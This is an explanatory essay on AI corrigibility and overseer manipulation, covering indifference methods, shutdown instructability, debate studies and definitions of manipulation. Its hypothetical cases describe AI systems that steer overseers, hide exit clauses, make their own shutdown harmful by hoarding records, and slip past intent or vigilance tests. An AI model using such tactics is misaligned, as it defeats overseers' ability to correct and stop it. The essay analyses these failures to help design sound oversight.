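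Designers must also decide what the AI should respond to instead of the decision it could influence. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Because the robot earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, it gives wristbands to everybody, including teenagers. A human checks only one visitor in a hundred, so the robot is rarely penalized for a mistake.

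One remedy bases the drinks reward on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked their age. The robot cannot influence the answer, so it stops handing out wristbands to people it believes are too young. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this remedy where people are supposed to have actual control. An AI that responded to what the overseer would have decided after a plain message could, like the servants who read Alice's mind, ignore the overseer's real decision, and the system would then fail the causal test. Causal indifference avoids this problem because the AI still obeys the real command.

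A strong argument for indifference is that, according to Armstrong and O'Rourke, it would persist even if the AI became much more capable than the people in charge, and designers can apply it to a reward they do not fully understand. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that gains nothing from deceiving people, rather than a ban on deception, and indifference has the same aim.

However, the argument depends on a correct graph. *Discovering Agents* (2022) warns that path-based analysis of incentives can fail when the rules that govern other variables depend on each other. It gives the example of a recommender that uses a model of its users, where the result depends on how designers obtained the model. Farquhar and colleagues add that experiments generally cannot reveal path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so designers must calculate them in a simulation or make further assumptions.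 Someone must also make the ethical decision about which parts of a person count as delicate.

### Influence without an incentive

An AI that gains nothing by steering the overseer may still steer them as a side effect. In the last column of the table, the AI prefers the irresistible message because of the better terms, and the overseer approves the plan regardless of what they wanted. In a similar example from Carey and Everitt, manipulation brings the AI a little extra reward apart from its effect on the overseer's request. Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the AI manipulates the overseer and then obeys. As a result, some people who wanted a shutdown don't ask for one, and people are worse off on average than if the AI had shut down.

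Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender system, assuming that users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. The objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate system causes more because it keeps showing people what they already like. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed by influence the system has no incentive to exert. The researchers suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, since these already withstand pressure from many directions, but know of no general way to prove stability.

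In his essay, Armstrong argues that indifference can at best turn manipulation into a random walk, a series of steps in random directions. This would be a real improvement, because after 100 one-point steps, a system that always pushes the same way has moved someone 100 points, while a random walk typically ends about 10 points from where it started. But side effects need not be random. If the articles that interest a person most also tend to make their views more extreme, an accurate recommender will push them the same way every day, even though it gains nothing from changing their views.

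An indifferent AI also has no reason to avoid steering when two messages look equally good to it. In the table, the plain and irresistible messages tie whenever there is no extra benefit, so an accident of training could decide which one the AI sends. *Corrigibility Transformation*, which proposes a method for making an AI accept changes to its goal, faces the same difficulty. The method lets the AI refuse a change without penalty and values each action as if the AI had refused. It then adds a small bonus for not refusing. Since the AI could have refused without penalty, it has no reason to put effort into preventing the change, for example by disabling a switch. In a small simulated world, agents trained this way usually disabled an improper shutdown signal but accepted the proper one, while agents trained by the other methods in the test almost never did both.

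But the method does not strictly discourage ways of preventing a change that use no resources, so the paper advises designers to make interference require them. This is feasible for a switch but much harder for conversation, because an AI that has to write to the overseer anyway may need no more resources to send a misleading message than an honest one.

*Corrigibility Transformation* also criticises a recent proposal by Elliott Thornley, in which an AI decides as if it could not affect how long it will keep running. This removes a reason to avoid shutdown, but it can also let very unlikely events dominate the AI's choices. Utility indifference can cause a similar problem, because an AI that plans as if approval were certain may put most of its effort into a plan that hardly any overseer would approve.

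Indifference also gives the AI no reason to correct mistakes. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' simulations, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the shorter path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes that path, while an agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way round. But when the researchers make one action in ten random, this second agent sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the shorter path. Similarly, an indifferent AI would not set out to mislead an overseer about a contract, but if the overseer misread it and approved, the AI would go ahead.

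The AI also has no reason to warn anyone. A warning about the exit clause helps the hospital only by changing the overseer's decision, and the AI's objective leaves out that effect. If the warning takes any effort to write, the AI does better by not writing it. Carey and Everitt show that indifference leads to safe shutdown only if we assume that overseers will still ask for shutdown when they need it. They suggest training AI systems to explain the consequences of their plans, or having AI advisers debate a plan's merits. *Corrigibility Transformation* relies on the AI's original goal to keep people informed, so designers would have to include that task in the goal.

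## Requiring truthful information and sound decisions

A designer could require that what an AI system tells its overseer is true, or that the overseer ends up making a sound decision, without limiting the system's influence or its incentive to steer the overseer.

### Telling only truths

Nayebi makes truthfulness one of five separate objectives for an AI system. In order of priority, the system should:

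1. wait for the overseer's approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. say only true things;
4. avoid irreversible changes;
5. do its ordinary task well.

The system maximises a weighted sum of its scores on the five objectives. For truthfulness, it scores 1 if every sentence it has sent is true and −1 otherwise. A sentence is true if it correctly describes the state of the world and what the system has observed.

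The weights have to be far enough apart that a lie never raises the system's total score. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the last three objectives have weights of 60, 40 and 1. A lie lowers the score by 2 × 60 = 120 points. It could add at most 40 points on reversibility and 20 on the task, so the system never lies. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch working and sends only true messages.

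A real system would have to learn these scores from data, and Nayebi's proof allows for some error. Give the first objective a weight of 110 and let an irreversible step score −1. The probability that the system lies, fails to wait for approval or does something irreversible is then at most

0.092 × (planning error + 4 × scoring error).

The planning error is how far the system falls short of the best possible score. The scoring error is the largest gap between the learned score and the true one in any situation. If both are 0.1 points, the probability is at most 4.6 percent. But if the learned score counts even one false sentence as true, it is wrong by 120 points in that situation, and the bound rises far above 100 percent and no longer limits the probability.

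Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with tests such as TruthfulQA, which checks whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Such a test averages over its questions, but the bound depends on the worst case. Nayebi also expects systems that work for hours and use other software to need richer data than these tests provide.

Even perfect scoring would guarantee only that each sentence is true. An empty message contains no false sentences, so it gets a perfect score. So does "The price is 10 percent below the market rate, and two other hospitals have signed", even if the message leaves out a ruinous exit clause in the contract. The prosecutor who steered the judge also reported every finding truthfully. If the system's ordinary task rewards it for signed contracts, it will choose whichever true message gets the most approvals.

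A 2026 version of Nayebi's proposal adds a penalty for changing the probability that the system enters its "off" state within a set number of steps. The formula takes the highest probability over all the ways that people and the rest of the surroundings might behave. Like empowerment, this maximum stays the same when a message persuades everyone to leave the switch alone, so the penalty does not discourage the system from sending such a message.

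### Telling everything that matters

A stronger rule would require the system to disclose every relevant fact. Someone would have to define which facts are relevant, because a system required to disclose everything could send the overseer thousands of pages and hide the exit clause as effectively as if it had left it out.

A definition that calls a fact relevant if learning it would change the overseer's decision can miss facts that matter only in combination. Suppose the supplier may double its prices if the hospital orders more than 10,000 units a year, and the hospital will soon need 12,000. An overseer who expects to order 8,000 might sign after learning either fact alone, but not after learning both. A system that checked facts one at a time would withhold both. The definition also covers facts that sway people for bad reasons. If an overseer would favour a supplier whose director went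 to their old school, the system would have a duty to mention the school.

Decision theory has a better definition. It defines the value of information as how much more a person could gain, on average, by learning something before they choose. In the earlier example, where one contract in five loses the hospital €3 million and the rest gain it €1 million, a warning raises the average gain from €0.2 million to €0.8 million. Knowing about the clause is worth the difference, €0.6 million per contract, while knowing about the school is worth nothing.

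This calculation depends on what the overseer stands to gain or lose. Suppose the hospital's current supplier is closing, so that any new contract is worth an extra €4 million. Even a ruinous contract is now worth signing, so knowing about the clause is worth nothing. A verifier therefore needs a model of the overseer's values to tell whether a system has disclosed everything relevant.

In the off-switch game, a simple model of human control, an AI system can act at once, wait for a person's approval or shut itself down. Nayebi cites a result by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information, or the system less, can reduce the system's incentive to wait, because waiting conveys information. Nayebi's design avoids this by rewarding the system directly for waiting, regardless of what the person or the system knows.

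### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt place a condition on the overseer's decision itself. Let U be the overseer's utility, with 0 as a neutral result, and let U₀ be the utility they would get if the system shut down. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | info] < E[U₀ | info], then H = 0.
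- **Caution:** E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Obedience is the familiar causal test. Vigilance means that the overseer asks for shutdown whenever, given their information, including the system's messages, letting the system continue has lower expected utility than stopping it. This expected utility depends on what the system will actually do, so an overseer who trusts a false message can fail to be vigilant. The system must ensure that the overseer is vigilant with probability 1, though the overseer may ask for shutdown more often than necessary.

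Caution requires that shutdown do no harm on average. Without this condition, a system could make itself indispensable, for example by keeping the only copy of a hospital's patient records. A vigilant overseer would then have no reason to stop it, because stopping it would do more harm than letting it run.

In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, half of all users value the conversation (l = 1) and half do not (l = 0). If the chatbot leaves them alone, they ask for what they want, so h = l. If it manipulates them, they ask for the opposite, so h = 1 − l. The chatbot then carries on (s = 1) or shuts down (s = 0), and the user's utility is

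u = s(2l − 1).

Continuing the conversation is therefore worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who does not, while shutdown is worth 0 to both. The table shows the result of each combination of manipulating or respecting the user and obeying or inverting the request.

| Chatbot's policy | Utility if the user values the conversation | Utility if the user does not | Average | Obedient? | User vigilant? |
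|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | 1 | 0 | ½ | yes | yes |
| Manipulate and obey | 0 | −1 | −½ | yes | no |
| Manipulate and invert | 1 | 0 | ½ | no | yes |
| Respect and invert | 0 | −1 | −½ | no | yes |

All four policies are cautious, but only "respect and obey" meets all three conditions. The chatbot that manipulates and obeys passes the causal test, like the irresistible message, but fails on vigilance because users who dislike the conversation ask it to continue. The chatbot that manipulates and inverts leaves users vigilant only in a technical sense. Those who dislike the conversation do not ask for shutdown, but they don't need to because the chatbot shuts down anyway.

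"Respect and obey" and "manipulate and invert" give every user the same result, but the second policy works only if the chatbot knows how its manipulation distorts requests. Carey and Everitt show the danger with an example in which an operator has one of three preferences, and manipulation makes them report the next one along. A system that manipulates the operator and corrects for the distortion achieves an average utility above ⅔. If the operator is immune to manipulation, the system wrongly adjusts an accurate report and the average falls to −⅔, which is worse than shutting down. A system that respects and obeys gets ⅔ whether or not the operator can be manipulated.

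The three conditions together guarantee that the overseer's expected utility is at least zero. To see why, divide the situations an overseer might face into two groups, according to what they know:

1. In some situations, letting the system go on is worse than stopping it. A vigilant overseer asks for shutdown and an obedient system shuts down, so the overseer gets exactly what stopping gives them.
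2. In all other situations, letting the system go on is at least as good as stopping it, whatever the overseer asks for.

On average across both groups, the overseer does at least as well as if the system always shut down, so E[U] ≥ E[U₀]. Caution means that E[U₀] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

Nayebi uses this result to show that a system with the five objectives benefits people on average. The objectives make the system obedient, but the proof also assumes caution and vigilance, and steering can destroy vigilance. Nayebi also shows that a system can meet the 2015 button conditions that apply to a single decision and still leave people worse off.

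### What a vigilant overseer may not know

Carey and Everitt write that a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. This seems too strong for withheld information. Suppose the system never mentions exit clauses. One contract in five is ruinous, but an overseer who signs every contract still does better on average than one who stops them all, and is therefore vigilant. The system meets all three conditions, although it has withheld information worth €0.6 million per contract. The steered judge was vigilant in the same sense, because a conviction was no worse than an acquittal after a positive test.

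Vigilance does limit what the system can hide. If half of all contracts were ruinous, signing one without further information would lose €1 million on average, so an overseer who signed because of a vague reassurance would fail the condition. The guarantee is thus only that people do at least as well on average as they would by stopping the system, though they might do better with the facts.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable system could still manipulate people in other ways. It could change their mood, their preferences or their instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it did enough good to compensate. In their example, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Similarly, a system might save a hospital €1 million but manipulate its manager into spending €0.4 million on computers that only the system needs.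 The hospital is still €0.6 million better off, so a vigilant overseer need not stop the system. A system could also manipulate someone into being vigilant.

### If the overseer had wanted something else

The chatbot that manipulates and inverts gives users what they want, which raises the question of what they lose. Turner suggested in 2020 that people want to be able to correct AI systems because they might change their minds. He called a system non-obstructive if it would not get in their way when they did.

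Carey and Everitt turn this idea into a definition. They take a list of possible changes to a person's utility function, each with a matching change in the person's behavior. A policy is non-obstructive if E[U] ≥ E[U₀] after every change on the list, meaning the person never does worse on average than if the system had shut down. Michael Dennis, commenting on Turner's proposal, conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt proved a version of the conjecture, in which a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if a vigilant overseer stays vigilant after it.

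One half of the proof repeats the earlier argument. After such a change, the overseer still asks for shutdown when they need it and the system still obeys, so they do at least as well as they would by shutting it down. The other half involves finding a change in utility that makes a faulty system worse than shutdown. Suppose chatbot users come to hate being ignored, so that their utility is −10 if they ask for shutdown and the chatbot carries on. The chatbot that manipulates and inverts ignores the shutdown request of every user who values the conversation, so average utility falls to −5, below the zero that shutdown would give. The chatbot that respects and obeys never ignores a request, so its average stays at ½. Similarly, if an overseer sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they need, a change in utility can make that failure arbitrarily harmful.

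The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance also excludes some cases of steering. Suppose every overseer wants the supply contract and the system sends its irresistible message anyway. Everyone counts as vigilant because nobody needs to stop the plan. If the overseers came to dislike the contract, the message would still make them approve it. They would then no longer be vigilant, so the theorem does not cover this change. The system therefore passes, although it would have overridden anyone who disagreed. It fails the red-shoes test, however, because the plan would go ahead even if the overseers did not want it.

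Non-obstruction doesn't require caution either. A system that has made its own shutdown disastrous can satisfy the definition, because it only compares the result with what would happen if the system were shut down.

### How much utility a verifier has to know

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the system's task reward subject to the three conditions. It always produces a shutdown instructable policy if one exists, but using it requires knowing when the overseer is vigilant and the system is cautious. Vigilance and caution both depend on U, the utility function that input-based definitions were supposed to avoid.

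Small errors in U can change whether an overseer counts as vigilant. An overseer who signs without knowing about the clause is vigilant if a ruinous contract costs €3 million. If the true cost is €5 million, because the hospital would also have to close a ward, the same overseer loses €0.2 million on average and is not vigilant. Carey and Everitt point out that a correctable system was meant to protect people from this kind of error in its utility function.

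They reply that existing methods may come close without full knowledge of human values. For caution, designers can reward a system for keeping its effects small or reversible. For vigilance, they can use explanation and debate, along with indifference methods to remove the incentive to lie and interpretability tools to detect lies by examining the system's internal workings. Even a perfect lie detector would miss an omission, such as the exit clause that nobody mentioned, so designers would still have to rely heavily on explanation and debate.

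Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1. To estimate the effect of lapses, suppose stopping is always worth zero, vigilance fails with probability δ, and the largest possible loss is K. The overseer's average result is then no worse than −δK. For a contract that could lose €3 million and a failure rate of 1 percent, the average loss is at most €30,000, which a hospital might accept. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, K is so large that the same failure rate would be intolerable.

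### Whether debate helps overseers

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Across five experiments, 507 people took part.

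Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and the judges could question it, their accuracy did not improve (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). This supports giving the adviser an opponent rather than just having it explain more. But the judges were still wrong 42.4 percent of the time after a debate, and tossing a coin would make them wrong 50 percent of the time. An overseer who could tell sound contracts from ruinous ones with 57.6 percent accuracy, and signed only those that seemed sound, would gain about €0.21 million per contract, compared with €0.20 million from signing every contract.

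Combining judges worked better, and with weighted voting the accuracy of groups of people rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on it rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. They describe this as a benefit that carries over, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this drop could be due to chance. In panels of identical AI judges, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Replacing a human overseer with a weaker AI system would therefore not reliably ensure vigilance.

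Overseers' prior beliefs also matter. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, and that those who already held mainstream beliefs benefited most. This is discouraging if overseers already have false beliefs from the system they are supposed to control. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that it is also hard to meaningfully help people who can see the answers of an AI system they know is usually right.

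Debate may also work less well as systems become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but all four methods succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. Research reviewed by Carro and colleagues found that judges who see a debate do not consistently outperform judges who answer alone unless the debaters have information the judge lacks. In one experiment they cite, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Training that rewards debaters for winning gives both a reason to steer the judge, whose main protection is that the debaters want opposite verdicts.

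## Defining manipulation by intent, concealment and harm

A more direct way to close the loophole is to require in the definition of control that the AI system not manipulate its overseer. This requires a definition of manipulation precise enough for a verifier to use. Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions and found four recurring elements: an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. A system without the incentive can still steer people as a side effect, so a definition has to rely on the other three elements, or on a fifth idea popular with philosophers, that manipulation bypasses reason.

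### Intent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) explains a formal test of intent with an example. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys someone else's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. The test builds on an earlier one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018).

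In the earlier version, an agent that chooses action a intends to influence an outcome O if some alternative a′ would be at least as good once O is guaranteed:

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with O as it would be under a].

Here U is the agent's utility. If the agent acts for several reasons at once, O can be a set of outcomes, but it must be the smallest set that satisfies the inequality, which excludes side effects.

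In the approve-or-stop example, the AI expects a reward of 10 from the irresistible message and 5 from the plain one. If approval were guaranteed, the plain message would also bring 10, so the AI intends to influence the overseer's decision. Ward and colleagues' version is more exact because it specifies the situations in which the agent intends the outcome. Half of overseers would have approved the plan after the plain message, so the AI intentionally causes approval only from the other half.

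The result changes for an AI with utility indifference, which gets the same reward whether or not the overseer stops it. Suppose again that the irresistible message also wins better terms from the supplier, so it is worth 11. The table shows what the plain message would be worth if certain outcomes were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed in advance | Plain message, AI with ordinary reward | Plain message, indifferent AI |
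|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 |
| The overseer's approval | 10 | 10 |
| The better terms | 5.5 | 11 |
| Both | 11 | 11 |

For the AI with an ordinary reward, the plain message reaches 11 only if both outcomes are guaranteed, so it intends both. For the indifferent AI, guaranteeing the better terms is enough, so its effect on the overseer is a side effect, like the destroyed car, even though every overseer approves the plan. A ban on intentional steering would therefore permit the kind of steering that indifference fails to prevent. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone intends. Indirect intent would include this case if the AI foresaw the effect, but neither formal definition does.

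The test's result also depends on which alternative actions are considered. If the AI can send either of two equally irresistible messages, one is as good as the other even if no outcome is guaranteed, so the smallest set of intended outcomes is empty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by comparing an action only with a chosen reference set, often a default such as doing nothing. Someone has to choose that default, much as designers had to choose a baseline for penalties on changed values.

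A more basic difficulty is that good advisers also intend to influence people. An AI might warn an overseer about a ruinous exit clause because it wants the hospital to avoid the loss. The warning would be pointless if the overseer were going to end the contract anyway, so the AI intends to change the decision. Intent alone therefore can't define manipulation, though it may be part of the definition.

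If the definition also requires a false belief, it narrows to deception. In a 2023 paper, Ward and three co-authors defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. This covers some omissions. If the AI knows about the exit clause and praises the price so that the overseer will assume there is no such clause, it deceives them without saying anything false. The definition does not cover the prosecutor who designed a misleading test, because the judge correctly believed that a defendant with a positive result was as likely to be innocent as guilty. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39 percent of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

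### Steering without a plan

The formal test requires the agent's own probabilities and utilities, which nobody can read directly from a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that the first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

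Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence revealed what the text was about or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling an AI system that its overseer had already approved a plan could mislead a tester in the same way.

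The behavioural test can also miss steering that a system has learned as a habit. Researchers trained an agent in the video game CoinRun on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end. By this test, the agent had not intended to get the coin, although training had rewarded it for doing so.

Suppose training rewards an AI system for approved plans, and the system learns to open every message with reassuring phrases that make overseers less careful. If a tester guarantees approval, the system may still write the same phrases. By this test, the system has no intent to win approval, even though it learned the phrases because they won approval during training. Carroll and colleagues include intent to separate systematic manipulation from accidents, and this steering is systematic. They suggest a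 looser standard, which requires only that the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour affects some objective, but they add that researchers do not agree on what this means. It makes little difference to the overseer whether the planning happened in the system or only in the process that trained it.

### Concealment

Defining manipulation by covertness shifts attention from the AI system to the person it influences. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that it works by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. This account fits the system that talked users out of booking by raising doubts about the weather, because users would probably have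 ignored those doubts had they known why the system raised them.

But people often manipulate each other in the open. Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. People usually notice when they are being nagged. An AI system could likewise ask for the same approval every hour and remind the overseer each time how many patients are waiting. The overseer would know exactly what the system was doing and might still give in.

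One reply is that influence can be visible and still count as manipulation, as long as the intention behind it is hidden. This covers a friend who pretends to be hurt, but not an AI system that openly states that it wants approval and will keep asking. It also doesn't cover the prosecutor, because the judge already knew the prosecutor's aim and choice of test.

The covertness criterion is also too broad, because AI systems influence people in many ways that nobody understands. Carroll and colleagues note that even designers may not know what strategies a system has learned, so a lot of its behaviour may already count as covert. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system tried to change their minds may itself prompt them to answer yes.

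### Whether disclosure removes the influence

Labels and warnings may not protect people from manipulation, as they should if concealment were what gave it its power. Salvi and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" label and a warning hardly reduced a chatbot's influence on which book people chose. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites evidence that labelling a chatbot as AI can increase people's trust in it. Both kinds of label give people a reason for caution but do not show them how the influence works.

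Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested much more detailed disclosure. They randomly assigned 488 people to talk to a chatbot with or without an interface called DISARM. Both groups used the same chatbot, which was instructed to steer them towards a harmful goal without revealing it. Someone who asked about managing money, for example, might hear arguments for risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned its users that the chatbot could be manipulative, then labelled each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a label to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

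People rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent reduction. With DISARM, people also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, and their intention to follow its advice fell by a smaller amount.

Disclosure therefore removed most of the influence in this experiment. It is less clear that disclosure removed manipulation in particular, because no participant talked to an honest chatbot. A warning that a chatbot may be manipulative could make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. An overseer who dismissed a true warning about an exit clause because of such a label would be worse off. It is also unclear which part of DISARM helped, since people received the warning, the labels and the hidden goals together.

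The labels were reliable only because they came from the chatbot itself. Before writing each reply, it recorded which tactic it would use, and DISARM displayed that record. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers classified 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model classified the same replies, and its agreement with the researchers was 0.11 or less. An AI system that was really trying to steer its overseer would not usually disclose its tactics, and a system that steers by habit would have no record of them.

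### Bypassing reason

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments. This suggests that manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Hypnosis and subliminal messages would be clear cases if they were as effective as they are in films. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this definition is too strict to cover ordinary manipulation. For example, someone who gives in to a guilt trip has thought about what to do and considered their guilt in deciding.

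Much manipulation depends on the victim's ability to reason. If an AI system tells a careful overseer that every comparable hospital has signed a contract, the overseer may sensibly infer that other experts have checked it. An overseer who could not make this inference would be harder to manipulate.

A weaker version requires only that the influence exploit a bias. For example, patients are more likely to accept an operation if a surgeon tells them that 90 percent of patients survive it than if told that 10 percent die. Some writers defend such framing because the surgeon has to present the figures in some form. Noggle's survey counters with an analogy to a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but this does not entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, an AI system has to put some fact first, but that does not justify choosing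 the order that wins the most approvals. Philosophers disagree, however, about which psychological mechanisms make an influence manipulative.

The mechanism of influence may not be what matters. Suppose a hospital would gain €1 million by signing a contract if a particular clause never takes effect, and lose €3 million if it does. An AI system truthfully tells an overseer that a similar clause once ruined a hospital, and the overseer stops the contract out of fear.

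| | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the clause takes effect | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average result of signing | loses €1 million | gains almost €1 million |
| Overseer's decision after the message | stop | stop |

In both cases the influence follows the same path, from the message to fear and from fear to the decision:

M → fear → H → S

The message, the fear and the decision are the same in both cases, so the probabilities along this path are too. The fear is in proportion to the danger only in the first case, which is why that case looks like a fair warning and the second like scaremongering. To tell them apart, a verifier needs the odds, the overseer's values and a standard for how much fear a given danger justifies. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition does not provide that standard, since it allows an overseer to stop a system more often than necessary.

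Checking whether the decision was right is not enough either. If the AI told the overseer that Contract A was certain to ruin the hospital, the overseer would be right to stop it, but for a bad reason. A norm of good reasoning separates persuasion from manipulation here. Bayes's rule is an obvious candidate for beliefs, but the prosecutor could steer even a judge who followed it perfectly, and nobody has a comparable formula for guilt, fear and desire.

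Noggle proposed an account of this kind in 1996. On his view, a manipulator tries to make someone depart from what the manipulator regards as the right standards for belief, desire or emotion. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk calls this the most influential account and says it avoids the counterexamples that undermined definitions based on hidden influence or bypassed reason, but he thinks it fails. It is also harder for a verifier to apply, because the verifier would need to know the AI system's own view of how people ought to think as well as its intentions.

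Researchers who build tests often combine several criteria. *CogManip* (2026), a set of tests for language models, defines manipulation as covert, strategic influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation and serves the manipulator's goals. Each added requirement excludes more cases. This definition leaves out the open guilt trip, and perhaps also steering that a system has learned by habit. If any one criterion were sufficient, the definition would cover too much, since an honest warning is intentional and much harmless influence goes unnoticed.

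### Harm

Harm seems easier to observe than intentions or standards of reasoning. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Suppose an irresistible message leads the overseer to sign a ruinous contract. The overseer would have been better off with the plain message, so by this definition the irresistible message did harm.

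But manipulation can benefit people. Many more people are registered as organ donors when agreement is the default on the form, partly because changing a default takes effort. One may approve of the result and still think that the form exploits inertia. An AI system could use the irresistible message only for contracts that would gain the hospital €1 million. Overseers who would have stopped these contracts by mistake are better off, so by this standard the system harms nobody. But they can no longer stop a contract, so a clause that excludes only harmful manipulation makes their control depend on the system being right.

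Honest advice can also do harm. If the AI gives the overseer all the relevant facts, the supplier may still unexpectedly go bankrupt. The hospital would then have been better off without the advice, but the AI did not manipulate the overseer.

The loss of independent judgement could itself count as a harm. Susser and colleagues consider the damage to autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life, more serious than any financial loss. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their work, objects that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to show the loss by experiment. Even if Susser and colleagues are right, this harm does not help a verifier much. To detect it, the verifier must already know which influences undermine a person's judgement, and the definition of manipulation was supposed to settle that.

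Some researchers therefore decide whether an influence is manipulation before they judge whether it is wrong. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), whose list of tactics Smith and colleagues used for their chatbot, takes this approach. It allows for beneficial manipulation, but manipulation must still be defined without mentioning harm. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), current frameworks can't yet reliably distinguish manipulation by AI agents from legitimate persuasion or helpful support.

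### Where European rules draw the line

Legislators have had to choose a definition anyway. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and its main test combines most of these criteria:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
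3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

"Objective or effect" means that the second condition does not require intent, which helps it cover systems that steer people by habit rather than by intent. However, "purposefully" in the first condition seems to require intent. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discussed a draft with the same wording and proposed reading "purposefully" in terms of behaviour, so that a system need not reason as a person does. They also recommended reading "subliminal" broadly enough to cover people who notice a message but not how it affects them.

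In the hospital example, the test would probably cover an irresistible message that led an overseer to sign a ruinous contract, if the loss counted as significant harm. It would not cover the same message if the contract were profitable. It would also be hard to apply to a system that persuaded its overseer never to switch it off, if no harm seemed likely to follow. These limits are reasonable in a law against harmful products, but they leave gaps in a definition of control.

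Slow changes pose a further problem. Franklin and colleagues warned that a rule about behaviour could overlook a system that changes people's preferences now and their behaviour much later, and they wanted the law to mention preferences. Krook thinks the Act covers cumulative harm but is unlikely to prevent it when each conversation with a chatbot looks insignificant.

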